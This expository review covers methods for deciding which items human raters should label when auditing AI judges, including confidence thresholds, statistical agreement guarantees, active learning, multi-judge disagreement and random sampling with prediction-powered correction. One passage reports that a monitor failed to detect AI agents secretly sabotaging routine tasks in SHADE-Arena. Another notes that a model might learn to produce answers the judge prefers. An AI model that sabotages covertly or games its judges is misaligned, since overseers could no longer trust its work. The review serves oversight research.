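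This is not strong evidence that routing fails in general. The raters were lay people recruited online, and experts might have done far better on the science questions. Xu and colleagues tested only one model. They also put the study's statistical power at 5.4%, so a study of this size would detect a real gain of 0.4 points only about one time in twenty. On FACTS Search, the task most like fact-checking, routing raised accuracy by about 1.7 points. This gain is close to the 1.6 points that Jain and colleagues found, but it amounts to only three questions out of 180.

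### Predicting who will do better

A threshold on the judge's confidence uses no information about the human raters. Learning to defer is meant to correct this by training a routing rule on items with a human label, an AI label and a reference label. The rule predicts whether the human or the AI is more likely to be right.

All 12 FACTS Search questions that people got right and the AI got wrong needed a single search, such as finding the oldest film that a particular actress produced. The questions that only the AI got right needed several facts in sequence, such as who won the presidential election in the year a certain politician was born. A router could therefore send single-search questions to people, but nobody has tested this rule on new questions.

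Any such rule can go out of date. Learning-to-defer methods usually treat human accuracy as fixed, but Jain and colleagues found that the average unaided rating improved from 75.1% to 82.7% correct between their first and last rounds. A rule trained on the first round would have sent these raters too few sentences.

### Promising a minimum rate of agreement

A threshold that worked on one sample may do worse on the next. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, offer a way to choose one with a statistical guarantee. The user picks a maximum rate of disagreement with people, α, and an acceptable chance that the guarantee fails, δ. The method then finds a threshold for which, with probability at least 1 − δ:

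P(judge's label matches the human majority, given that its confidence reaches the threshold) ≥ 1 − α

The method needs a sample of items with human labels, usually about 500. It starts with a very strict threshold, counts how often the accepted labels differ from the human ones, and works out how high the true disagreement rate could plausibly be. It then relaxes the threshold step by step and stops before this upper bound exceeds α.

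Suppose that α and δ are both 10% and that 100 items in the sample pass a threshold. If five of the AI judge's labels differ from the human labels, the upper bound on the disagreement rate is about 9% and the threshold is acceptable. If six differ, the bound is just over 10% and the threshold fails, even though the observed rate is 6%.

This margin makes a large difference. On summaries of online posts, Jung and colleagues aimed for 90% agreement and repeated the test on 1,000 random splits of the data. When GPT-4 labelled every item, agreement never reached the target. When they chose GPT-4's threshold from the observed rate, with no margin, agreement reached the target in 47.5% of the splits. The full method reached it in 90.8% of the splits, in line with the promised 90%, and labelled 55.7% of the items.

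The full method also saves money by trying cheap judges first. If a small model isn't confident enough, the item goes to a larger one. If no model is confident enough, the system gives no label, and a developer would send the item to people.

The guarantee holds even if the confidence measure is poor, but the judge then has to leave more items unlabelled. Jung and colleagues found that GPT-4's label probabilities and its stated confidence both overestimated its agreement with people, with an average gap of about 22 percentage points on one data set. They reduced the gap to under 10 points by showing the model a few choices made by each of five human annotators, having it predict how each would vote, and averaging the predictions.

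Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, aim to accept more items by making a weaker promise. Their method is meant to keep the error rate among accepted labels at or below α on average, over all the samples that the developer might have drawn. The threshold must satisfy:

errors among accepted sample items ≤ α × number of accepted sample items − 1

With α at 10% and 100 accepted items, this method allows nine errors, while the stricter one allowed five. But the error rate at the particular threshold a developer ends up with may well exceed the limit.

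The published proof of this promise has a gap, because it treats a new item as interchangeable with the items used to choose the threshold. For example, if a judge guesses at random on ten sample items and α is 10%, the rule accepts every future label if all ten guesses are right, and otherwise accepts none. All ten will rarely be right, but when they are, half of the accepted labels will be wrong. The stricter method would reject this threshold, because ten correct guesses out of ten still leave an upper bound of about 21% on the error rate. The gap seems to matter little with larger samples and better judges. In tests with 1,000 sample items and a 10% limit, the average error rate was between 9.7% and 9.9%.

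### What the guarantees cost and assume

A guarantee doesn't make the judge more accurate. It limits which labels a developer accepts, and people have to rate the rest. These are results from Jung and colleagues on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of two models:

| Target agreement with people | Share of items the AI judges labelled |
|---|---|
| 75% | 91.4% |
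| 80% | 72.1% |
| 85% | 55.4% |
| 90% | 31.8% |

At the 90% target, people would still have to rate about two-thirds of the items. Badshah and colleagues found a similar pattern on MT-Bench, where their largest judge labelled 54.3% of the items with a 10% error limit and 7.2% with a 5% limit. All these judges are much weaker than current models, which could probably label more.

Both methods assume that future items resemble the labelled sample. *SCOPE* formally assumes exchangeability, meaning that swapping sample items with future ones would not change the probabilities. A new kind of prompt can break this condition, and so can a model that has learned to produce answers the judge prefers. The table above comes from a mild test, in which the sample and the test items contained answers from different models. The method still met its target in more than 90% of runs, but the conversations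 came from the same site, so the test provides little evidence about how the method would perform under a larger change.

Both methods have practical limits too. They compare pairs of answers, and the main experiments mostly left out ties. *SCOPE* also needs the model's internal probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

The items the judge leaves to people may be hard for people too. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human ratings for each of 600 conversations. On average, 90.2% of raters sided with the majority on items the AI judges labelled, compared with 81.5% on items the judges declined to label. A single human label is weaker evidence on the declined items, because another person might well have chosen differently.

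### Agreement is not correctness

Both guarantees concern agreement with human labels. Badshah and colleagues count a judgement as correct only if it picks the answer that people preferred. If people preferred the wrong answer, the judge is marked correct for repeating their mistake and incorrect for avoiding it.

An example published by Jung and colleagues shows how this can happen. A user asked who "Nicola Tesla" was. One model replied only that Tesla was a great electrical engineer. The other wrote a full paragraph that called Tesla "she" and credited the inventor with discovering alternating current. Every human rater and the AI judge preferred the second answer. It may still be more helpful overall, but their agreement did not make it accurate.

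The promise also applies to the accepted items as a whole. Suppose 50 of 1,000 accepted items concern dangerous advice and the judge is wrong on all of them. If it makes no other mistakes, its error rate is 5%, which is within a 10% limit.

### Confident mistakes never reach a person

Routing's main weakness is that it hides the judge's confident mistakes. If the judge is wrong with high confidence, its label stands and the item never gets the human rating that might have exposed the dispute.

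These mistakes were common even where routing worked. The figures from Jain and colleagues imply that the AI fact-checker got about 236 of the 1,918 sentences wrong. About 111 of those errors were among the 280 sentences sent to people. The other 125, more than half, were among the sentences that kept the AI's label.

Asking people to rate the remaining 1,638 sentences would have been an expensive way to find the AI's errors. The human majority was right on about 82% of them and the AI on about 92%. Even if people had labelled all 125 of the AI's errors correctly, they would have been wrong in about 70% of their disagreements with it. Someone would then have had to review about 400 disputed sentences to find the 125 errors. When the AI's confidence is a useful guide to its accuracy, routing by confidence is a sensible way to spend a limited budget, even though it misses some errors.

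Routing by confidence is much less sensible when confidence is uninformative. Xu and colleagues tested 39 ways of measuring confidence on three deception tasks. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 means confidence carries no information. The best method scored 0.81 on 191 questions from all the sources used for routing, but no method scored above 0.53 on the deception tasks. Recalibrating the confidence scores can't fix this, because they contain little or no signal to adjust.

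Xu and colleagues trace the failure mainly to SHADE-Arena, a set of transcripts in which an AI agent does routine work and may also be carrying out a secret act of sabotage. The model was right on only 59.4% of the 106 transcripts, although its confidence remained high. (The evidence is slightly inconsistent, as their plot for this task shows accuracy rising with confidence. Pooling the three tasks may have hidden a weak signal in this one.)

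People and the model disagreed on about 60% of the SHADE-Arena transcripts. Given their accuracies, people must have been right and the model wrong on roughly a fifth of all the transcripts. Human labels would have flagged those cases as disagreements, while routing left accuracy on the task unchanged. But the labels alone would not have settled who was right, so a more careful reviewer would have had to check the disputed transcripts. About 67% of all the transcripts contained sabotage, so calling every one suspicious would have been more accurate than either the people or the model.

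Confidence is especially misleading when the judge has a consistent bias, because repeated runs measure only how often it gives the same verdict. In Im's customer-service test, the judge almost always repeated its verdict, yet it was wrong on more than 40% of the conversations. A threshold based on repeated runs would have accepted nearly all of its mistakes.

A better measure of confidence can catch some biases. *SCOPE* shows the judge each pair of answers in both orders and averages the two probabilities it gives each answer. If the judge gives 95% to whichever answer comes first, the average is 50%, and the pair counts as highly uncertain. If it gives 95% to the longer answer in either order, the average stays at 95%, so the measure doesn't catch a bias towards length.

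Routing also makes such problems hard to notice later. Once the system is running, people rate only the items on which the judge had low confidence. A developer can look for disputes among those items but can't use them to check the labels that the system accepted automatically. If accuracy on the accepted items fell from 95% to 85%, the new human labels would not show the drop.

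## The case for choosing items by what a human label would teach

Routing by confidence gives people the items on which the AI judge is least sure. Human labels on some of those items add very little information, because the question may divide people too. An alternative is to choose the items whose human labels would most improve the judge or the estimate of what people think. Machine-learning researchers call this active learning.

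Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *From Selection to Generation*, describe the usual loop for choosing which items to label. A developer trains a model on a few labelled items, uses it to pick the most informative items from a large unlabelled pool, has people label those, and trains the model again. The loop stops when the budget runs out or the model stops improving. For an AI judge, the training step could be as simple as adding examples to its prompt or rewriting its rubric.

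The difficulty is deciding which items are informative. Many rules pick the items on which the model is most uncertain. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, covers methods that do this and another that discards uncertain examples as unreliable. Both approaches can make sense, since a model may be uncertain because it lacks relevant information or because the question has no settled answer.

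### Asking where a committee splits

Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed one of the best-known selection rules in *Query by Committee* (1992). A committee of several models is trained on the same labelled items, so the models all fit those labels but may differ on new items. The rule selects an item that half of the committee classifies as positive and half as negative, and a human labels it next. With a large committee, either label rules out about half of the possible models that fit the earlier labels, which amounts to about one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no answer can give.

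In their simplest example, a player looks for a hidden number between 0 and 1 by naming numbers and learning each time whether the hidden one is higher or lower. Ten random guesses shrink the range that could still contain the number to a sixth of the original on average, while ten guesses that each halve the range shrink it to less than a thousandth. In both of the toy problems they studied, the error falls exponentially with the number of well-chosen questions, and much more slowly with random ones. *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1992) showed that even a committee of two achieves this exponential fall, provided that the information gained per question stays above some minimum.

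These results assume that one of the candidate models is exactly right and that the person answering never makes a mistake. Neither assumption holds when people grade AI outputs. Disputed items also become harder to find as the committee improves. Seung and colleagues note that the search time is inversely proportional to the error, so finding the next disputed item takes about ten times as long at 1% error as at 10%.

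### Separating ignorance from division

When people's answers vary, a split committee may mean only that the item is a toss-up. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, deal with this by scoring each item as follows:

information in a label = H[y | x, D] − E_θ[H[y | x, θ]]

Here x is the item, y its label, D the labels collected so far, and θ one version of the model that might be correct. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a 50/50 choice and 0 for a certain one. The first term is the uncertainty of the versions' average prediction, and the second is the average uncertainty of their individual predictions. The score is high when the versions are confident but contradict one another. If every version predicts 50/50, the two terms are equal and the score is zero. Houlsby and colleagues named this method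 Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD.

Query by committee counts votes, so it treats a 51% prediction the same as a 99% one. Houlsby and colleagues built a data set with a block of noisy points where the two classes meet. Vote counting did poorly on it, and so did a rule that picked the points with the highest total uncertainty. BALD had the best overall record, but the differences were much smaller on ordinary data sets, where vote counting often came close.

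Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, applies the same score to AI judges. Let p be the shares of all potential raters who would give an item each label, and let m be the current best estimate of p. Then:

H(m) = E[H(p)] + I(y; p)

The left side is the total uncertainty about the next person's label. The first term on the right is the expected disagreement among raters, called irreducible (or aleatoric) uncertainty because more labels would measure it but not reduce it. The second term is the information that one more label would give about p. It is called reducible (or epistemic) uncertainty because it comes from not knowing p.

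If 100 people have already graded a joke as funny or not and split evenly, the next label is equally likely to go either way, and it will barely change the estimated share of people who find the joke funny. If nobody has graded the joke and every possible split is equally likely, the best estimate is also 50/50, but the first label carries about 40 times as much information as the 101st label in the first case.

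A label can be worth even more when one is enough to settle the question. For example, nobody may have checked yet whether a date in an answer matches its source, but everyone who checks will find the same thing.

| Item | Total uncertainty | Expected division among raters | Information in the next label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke with 100 labels, evenly split | 1 bit | 0.993 bits | 0.007 bits |
| Joke with no labels, any split equally likely | 1 bit | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |
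| Date that nobody has checked | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

A rule that ranks items by total uncertainty would treat all three as equally worth labelling.

### A test with loaded dice

To estimate the two parts, Lail has the AI judge predict how raters would split and counts that prediction as a certain number of human labels. For example, a prediction that 60% of raters would pass an answer, if worth five labels, counts as three passes and two fails. If three human raters then fail the answer, the estimate falls to three passes out of eight, or 37.5%. A small statistical model, fitted to labels already collected, estimates how many labels each prediction is worth.

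The first experiment used 500 imaginary three-sided dice, because their true odds are known exactly. Each roll stood in for one rater's label. The judge, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra, read a description of each die, predicted the results of 100 rolls, and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100. The error is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true shares for the three faces, and ranges from 0 to 2.

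| What the description gave | Judge's error | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 0.53 | 90.9 |
| Weak information | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| Directional information | 0.41 | 59.1 |
| Strong information | 0.007 | 14.8 |

(Lail also gives 0.34 for the third error.)

The judge's confidence was highest when it had no information about the dice and low when its predictions were nearly perfect. Across individual dice, higher confidence went with slightly larger errors. Choosing the lowest-confidence dice for extra labels did no better than choosing at random. The judge's confidence may have reflected whether its forecast was the best guess available rather than whether it was accurate, since a forecaster who knows nothing about a die can be quite sure that even odds are the best guess.

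The two estimated parts did much better. The reducible part had a correlation of 0.66 with the actual error and only 0.08 with the true division. The irreducible part had a correlation of 0.45 with the true division and −0.12 with the error. But the statistical model was given which of the four kinds of description each die had, and a developer will rarely have such a clean signal of how much information the judge has. Total uncertainty also tracked the error fairly well, with a correlation of 0.57, because this judge predicted even odds when it lacked information. The dice results are therefore stronger evidence against using stated confidence than for separating the two kinds of uncertainty.

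### A test with 100 labels per item

The second experiment used ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which 100 people labeled each pair by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Lail used 3,113 pairs and set aside half of each pair's labels as the reference. Between zero and ten of each pair's remaining labels were visible at the start. Lail then used each rule to choose a tenth of the pairs to receive more labels, and measured how much closer the estimates came to the reference.

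| Rule for choosing pairs | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Most reducible uncertainty | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Random choice | 8.3 |
| Most total uncertainty in the judge's prediction | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

Ranking by reducible uncertainty removed 83% more error than ranking by total uncertainty, which did no better than chance. But choosing the pairs with the fewest labels worked about as well as ranking by reducible uncertainty. The benefit was also modest in absolute terms, at 15.0 units across the 311 chosen pairs. That is about 0.05 per pair, while the judge's own predictions were wrong by 0.46 on average.

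The statistical evidence is weaker than the 83% figure alone would lead a reader to think. Lail had planned to judge the method by a closely related score, which removed 12.7 units, but that score's advantage over total uncertainty was inconclusive (interval −2.2 to 9.4). The rule that removed 15.0 units had a clear advantage (interval 1.7 to 11.9), but this was an exploratory result among several comparisons.

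The tie with the simple rule arose because the statistical model treated nearly every prediction as worth about five labels, so the pairs differed mainly in how many real labels they had. A developer checking an AI judge usually has a pool in which most items have no labels, so choosing those with the fewest doesn't help. The developer would need to know which of the judge's predictions to distrust, and Lail has shown that this works only for the dice. If all the predictions deserve equal trust and no item has a label, ranking by reducible uncertainty is nearly the same as ranking by total uncertainty.

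The experiment therefore supports a narrower rule of not buying more labels for items that already have several. It also counted only the improvement on the items that received labels, not what could be learned from those labels about the other items.

### Using disagreement among AI judges

Measuring disagreement among several AI judges costs little and can be done before anyone labels an item. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used this disagreement to decide which questions to put to experts, and measured the effect on thousands of other items.

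The items were remarks by human mathematics tutors, but the task resembles grading AI outputs. Two education experts had written an early codebook, a set of definitions and examples for 29 labels such as "giving hint". Six models from different companies used it to label 6,595 remarks, with "none" as a thirtieth option. The researchers scored the disagreement on each remark as:

D = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c / log₂ 6

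Here p_c is the share of models that chose label c. The score is 0 if all six models agree, 0.39 if they split three against three, and 1 if they choose six different labels.

The researchers then tried three ways of using the experts' time:

- In *codebook verifying*, a model rewrote the definitions after reading disputed remarks, and the experts checked and edited its changes.
- In *question answering*, a model turned the disputes into general questions, such as how to tell two similar labels apart, and each expert answered 36 of them.
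- In *rationale labelling*, each expert labelled 60 disputed remarks and explained every choice, without seeing the models' labels.

In the last two, a model used the experts' input to rewrite the codebook. The six models then used each version to label 4,032 other remarks, with the experts' agreed labels as the reference. For workflows with several variants, the table gives the best one.

| Codebook | Accuracy | Time per expert |
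|---|---|---|
| Early version | 53.4% | – |
| Rewritten by AI alone | 53.1% | None |
| Codebook verifying | 53.7% | 0.9 hours |
| Question answering | 60.5% | 3.0 hours |
| Rationale labelling | 64.9% | 2.8 hours |
| Experts' own version after six months | 57.8% | About 300 hours |

The AI-only rewrite used disagreements from the same pool but did not improve accuracy. The models could find the confusing cases but could not resolve them without help. With 120 human labels and their explanations, accuracy on the other remarks rose by 11.5 percentage points, which is the kind of improvement active learning is meant to produce.

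The comparison with 300 hours is misleading, though. The experts did the short exercises after finishing the six-month project, so they could use what they had learned from it. The 300 hours also included labelling the 4,032 remarks used for the test. Rationale labelling came last of the three exercises, which may have given it a further advantage.

A more serious gap is that nobody asked the experts to explain randomly chosen remarks. Those explanations might have been almost as useful, so the study doesn't establish how much of the gain came from choosing disputed remarks. The selection rule also favoured remarks that covered many different confusions between labels, which could help by itself.

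In a separate check on 825 remarks, He, Zhou and colleagues found that the majority label of three models was less accurate when the models disagreed more. Some of this drop is arithmetic, because when all three labels differ, at most one can match the reference. The finding still supports using disagreement to find difficult items, but it doesn't show that labelling those items teaches the most.

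The committee also needs more than one model. Giving one model the personas of different experts changed its labels relatively little, with a kappa of about 0.68 to 0.90 between versions. Different models given the same persona agreed less, with a kappa of about 0.48 to 0.64.

### Predicting a dispute with a person

A developer could instead train a model to predict where a person would disagree with the AI judge, using items that both have already labelled. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, tested this kind of approach on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

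An AI model scored each paper on ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. A selection rule then chose a few aspects on which to consult a human score, and a statistical model combined the AI and human scores to predict the paper's average reviewer score. One rule chose the aspects with the largest predicted gap between the AI's score and the human's.

With two aspects per paper, this rule's average error was 0.08 to 0.14 points higher than the best rule's. That is a large difference, since with GPT-5-mini as the scorer, replacing AI scores with human scores on all ten aspects only reduced the error from about 0.70 to 0.48. Choosing aspects at random gave an average error 0.08 to 0.17 points higher than the best rule's, so predicting disagreement was hardly better than chance.

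The best rule used a different measure of what a human score would add. For a single aspect, the formula is roughly:

value of asking = β² × Var(H⊥)

H⊥ is the part of the human score that the AI scores cannot predict, and Var is its variance across papers. β measures how strongly H⊥ affects the final result.

The size of the gap between AI and human scores is a poor substitute for either quantity. Suppose that the AI scores every paper's clarity exactly 0.3 higher than people do. Subtracting 0.3 corrects its scores without another human label. Now suppose that the AI gives every paper 0.7 for rigour, while people's scores are spread evenly between 0.4 and 1.0. The average gap is only 0.15, but the AI's scores can't be used to tell which papers are more rigorous. A human label is useful in this second case, but only if it could change the decision.

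This experiment concerned aspects within a paper, so it is indirect evidence about choosing whole items. Tan and colleagues also collected no new human scores, but used a language model to extract scores from existing reviews. When the best rule could choose three aspects, it chose rigour of the claims, originality and significance for every paper, so a fixed list would have worked equally well.

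The rule never selected ethics at the budgets tested, because fewer than 4% of reviews discussed it and so its human scores hardly varied. Tan and colleagues recommend that people decide in advance which aspects always need human review, regardless of what the rule selects. A developer checking an AI judge could likewise decide in advance that rare but dangerous outputs always need human review.

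### When disagreement sampling wastes labels

Picking the items that AI judges dispute wastes labelling effort when the items are ambiguous. *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) used four models to sort 1,260 public comments on a US proposal about what food shops must stock to take part in a food-assistance programme. The models were 93% to 96% accurate at judging whether a comment supported the proposal, but they organised the arguments very differently. Najera and colleagues interpret deep disagreement as a sign that a comment makes several arguments at once, and they want people to read those comments to preserve the range of opinion. That is a good reason to involve people, but a human label naming one main argument for such a comment would teach a judge very little.

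Noisy raters are another source of waste. Suppose an item has one right answer, the judge rates every possible answer as equally likely, and a rater errs at random. A label from a rater who is always right carries 1 bit. If the rater is wrong 20% of the time, the label carries 0.28 bits, and at 40% only 0.03. Rules that pick hard items tend to pick the ones people get wrong most often, as happened with the lay raters in the mixed tasks that Xu and colleagues studied. For such items, it may be better to buy a few expert labels than many ordinary ones.

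Selecting items also takes time. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active and random selection for training models on pairs of answers labelled by an AI judge. Active selection took about 20 times as long per training cycle and did not consistently produce better models. It helped one fragile model, Gemma-2B, keep its general abilities in some runs where random selection caused them to collapse. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the study tested only one active rule. That rule chose prompts on which the model was uncertain, but then chose the pairs of answers where the model most strongly preferred one over the other, so the result is weak evidence about BALD.

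Finally, disagreement among AI judges cannot reveal a mistake that they all make. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label 1,000 sentence pairs from ChaosNLI, with the majority of 100 human labels as the reference. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth can be estimated as:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to only about 2.2 independent votes. Adding similar judges would barely help, because even an unlimited number with that correlation would be equivalent to about 2.6.

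The panel's majority label was wrong on 280 pairs. Of these errors, 251 were among the 681 pairs on which at least one judge dissented, an error rate of 37%. The other 29 were among the 319 pairs that all nine judges labeled the same way, an error rate of 9%. Disagreement was therefore a useful guide to errors here, though checking only the disputed pairs would miss the 29 unanimous errors.

The proportion could be very different elsewhere. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people were divided, and AI judges are likely to disagree about those too. In a pool where the judges agree on almost everything, most of their remaining errors could be unanimous, and labelling more of the disputed items would not show how many unanimous errors there are.

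## The case for random sampling

Routing, active learning and reviews of disputed items all give people a set of items that was not chosen at random. Such a set can be a good place to look for mistakes, but a developer can't use it to work out how common they are. Suppose that a judge is right on 950 of 1,000 items, and that 30 of its 50 mistakes are among the 100 items with the lowest confidence. A developer who reviewed only those 100 would find the judge right on 70% of them. A random sample of 100 would contain five mistakes on average, and would usually give an accuracy within about four percentage points of the true 95%.

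Supporters of random sampling want people to label items drawn at random from the whole pool. They also point out that a hand-picked set can make one rater look better than another even when the two are equally good.

### Raters who only look better

If three raters, A, B and C, each grade 80% of items correctly as pass or fail and make their mistakes independently, A and B will disagree on 32% of the items. Exactly one of them is right on each disputed item, so each is right on about half of them. C played no part in choosing these items and is still right on 80% of them. C therefore looks 30 percentage points better than A and B, although all three are equally accurate.

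This is a selection effect that works through regression to the mean. Choosing the items on which A and B disagree selects cases where one of them had bad luck, while C's luck on those items is ordinary. If C is an AI judge, a researcher could easily conclude that it outperforms people on difficult items.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, found this pattern in real data. One of their data sets had about 10,000 sentence pairs like those in ChaosNLI, each labelled by five people. Claude Sonnet 3, an older Anthropic model, labelled the same pairs. The researchers grouped the pairs by how many people had chosen the most common label, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle more than two raters:

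| People who chose the most common label | Share of pairs | People's agreement with one another | AI judge's agreement with the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The judge seems slightly ahead of people over all pairs, but it is well behind where people agree and well ahead where they disagree. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that contested items give a false impression of human-level judging, and recommend reporting results separately for each level of human agreement.

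They also showed that random labels can produce the same illusion. If two people give an item opposite labels, their agreement on it is zero. A coin toss must match one of them, so its average agreement with the pair is 50%.

The same caution applies to the row for unanimous pairs. People's agreement there is 1.00 because the researchers included only pairs on which all five people agreed, so some of the judge's shortfall may also come from this selection.

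### A human in the judge's place

He and colleagues keep the grouping but argue that the comparison between the last two columns is unfair. The judge is compared with a merged label, in which individual raters' quirks partly cancel out, while each person is compared with other individuals. Grouping by human disagreement then makes the human figure worse still, because the judge's scores play no part in forming the groups.

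They tested these objections on three software benchmarks:

- 1,163 summaries of computer code, each rated by three people for content, conciseness and fluency;
- the 400 descriptions of software changes mentioned earlier, rated by six people for how well they explain what changed and why;
- 124 pieces of code, rated by nine people for readability.

To make the comparison fairer, they held out one human rater at a time and measured that person's agreement with the median of the others, which they called the matched human baseline. On the contested descriptions, GPT-4's agreement with the merged label for "why" was 0.63, while people's agreement with one another was only 0.40. The matched baseline was 0.57, so most of GPT-4's lead disappeared and the rest was not statistically significant.

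Matching the target doesn't remove the selection effect, because the held-out person's ratings still helped determine which items counted as contested. As a further check, He and colleagues let three of the six raters choose the contested descriptions and used only the other three to measure agreement, repeating this for all 20 ways of dividing the panel. GPT-4's average lead was then 0.03. In a direct comparison with individual raters, however, it still had a small but significant lead of 0.07, so the apparent advantage may not be wholly an artefact.

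The code summaries had too few raters to divide in this way, and there the matched baseline left a large lead in place. On summaries whose content all three people had scored differently, GPT-4-turbo was 0.43 ahead. He and colleagues therefore put a person in the judge's place. They treated one rater as the judge, used the other two to decide which summaries were contested, and measured the lead again:

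| Rater treated as the judge | Lead, Java summaries | Lead, Python summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, where all three people differed | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| A human, where the other two people differed | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4-turbo, on the same items as the human | 0.26 | 0.30 |

The last two rows give the fairest comparison because they use the same summaries and the same two raters. The human had a larger lead than GPT-4-turbo in both languages. That lead isn't evidence that this person is better than people in general, so GPT-4-turbo's lead isn't evidence that it is either. The original contested groups were also small, with 23 Java summaries and 68 Python ones.

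Across all items, disputed or not, the held-out human raters outperformed the best AI judges from the original studies in all nine comparisons, by 0.03 to 0.30, though the readability difference was not significant. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, did not consistently perform better than the original judges.

He and colleagues also checked the top group, where raters were unanimous, by regrouping the items using only the other raters' scores, without the held-out human's. On "why", the held-out human's agreement in the top group fell from 1.00 to 0.76, but GPT-4 was still significantly behind. On readability, Mistral Large's shortfall in the top group halved and was no longer significant. In the same check, CodeVisionary, a method in which several AI agents negotiate a score, moved significantly ahead of the held-out human over all items. An AI judge can therefore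 be closer to the human consensus than one person is, but a lead that appears only on contested items is weak evidence of this.

For anyone who needs a single score, He and colleagues propose one that gives less weight to contested items. Each item's weight is:

weight = average distance between a random score and the human ratings − average distance between the human ratings

If the result is negative, the weight is zero. The final score is 0 for a judge that does no better than random scoring and 1 for a judge as close to individual raters as they are to one another. On "why", the contested half of the descriptions receives only 17% of the weight. This weighting makes rankings less noisy, but the score mostly reflects performance on clear items. A developer who wants to know how well the judge will do on everything it grades still needs an average over the whole pool.

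### From contested items to disputed ones

He and colleagues studied contested items, where the disagreement is among people. The selection effect works differently on disputed items.

When items are selected because the human and the judge disagree, the judge's own label helps to determine the selection, so the selection doesn't automatically favour the judge. If there are two possible labels, and a human and a judge are both 90% accurate and err independently, they disagree on 18% of items and each is right on half of those. Measured only on the disputed items, both would appear to be 50% accurate, far below their true accuracy, but neither would gain an advantage over the other.

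If either the human or the judge is more accurate, the disputed items exaggerate the difference. If the human is 90% accurate and the judge is 80% accurate, the human is right on 69% of the disputes and the judge on 31%. The ranking is correct, but the difference grows from 10 points to 38.

The full effect returns when someone labels the disputed items afterwards. Suppose that the human and the judge are each right on 900 of 1,000 items. The human's mistakes are random slips, while the judge's are systematic and would recur if it ran again. (Elangovan and colleagues describe human and machine errors in roughly these terms.) The same person then grades everything again, no more carefully than before:

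| Items | Number | Human accuracy, first reading | Human accuracy, second reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed | 180 | 50% | 90% |
| Agreed | 820 | 98.8% | 90% |
| All | 1,000 | 90% | 90% |

On a second reading, the rater makes new slips on different items, most of which the first reading got right. A developer who repeated only the disputed items would therefore wrongly think that the second reading had raised human accuracy by 40 points. A developer who rewrites the judge's rubric and finds fewer errors on the old disputes can make the same mistake. Retesting on a fresh random sample avoids this, because the sample would also include items on which the new rubric does worse.

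Some of the effect that He and colleagues found also applies directly to disputes between human raters and AI judges, because many of these disputes are over items that people disagree on among themselves. If people split three to two on an item, the judge must disagree with a randomly chosen person at least 40% of the time, whichever label it gives. A developer with several human labels per item should therefore use some labels to find the disputes and others to measure accuracy on them.

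### Correcting cheap labels with a random sample

Random sampling doesn't require throwing away the judge's labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine a large number of machine predictions with a small number of trusted labels. For a pass rate, the formula is:

estimate = judge's pass rate over the large pool + average of (human label − judge's label) over the random sample

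A pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0. The second term estimates the judge's bias and removes it. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the "difference estimator".

Suppose an AI judge grades 20,000 outputs and passes 82% of them. A person and the judge also grade a separate random sample of 400. Both pass 290 of these, both fail 50, only the judge passes 44, and only the person passes 16. The person's pass rate on the sample is (44 − 16) / 400, or 7 points, lower than the judge's, so the corrected pass rate for the 20,000 outputs is 82% − 7% = 75%.

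With n sampled items and N items in the large pool, the standard error is:

standard error = √(variance of the differences / n + variance of the judge's labels / N)

Here the standard error is √(0.145 / 400 + 0.148 / 20,000), or about 1.9 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 71.2% to 78.8%. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the human sample, so grading another 20,000 outputs with the judge would barely narrow the interval.

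Only the 60 disputed items contribute to the correction, but the 340 agreed items are needed to calculate its size. A developer who had collected only the 60 disputes would know that the judge was usually the more lenient side, but not whether the disputes came from 400 items or 4,000. The correction would be seven points for 400 items and less than one point for 4,000.

If the judge is poor, the corrected estimate can be less precise than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by using the judge's labels only as far as they help. In the example, the person passed 76.5% of the sample. The judge passed 83.5% of the sample but only 82% of the large pool, which suggests that the sample was slightly easier than the pool. The original method lowers the human figure by the full 1.5 points, while PPI++ lowers it by about 0.6. The size of the PPI++ adjustment depends on how closely the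 judge's labels correlate with the person's.

| Method | Estimated pass rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 82.0% | 81.5% to 82.5% |
| Human sample alone | 76.5% | 72.3% to 80.7% |
| Original correction | 75.0% | 71.2% to 78.8% |
| Improved correction | 75.6% | 72.1% to 79.1% |

The judge's own interval is by far the narrowest, and it does not overlap any of the other three. It measures only how precisely the developer knows the judge's pass rate, not the human pass rate.

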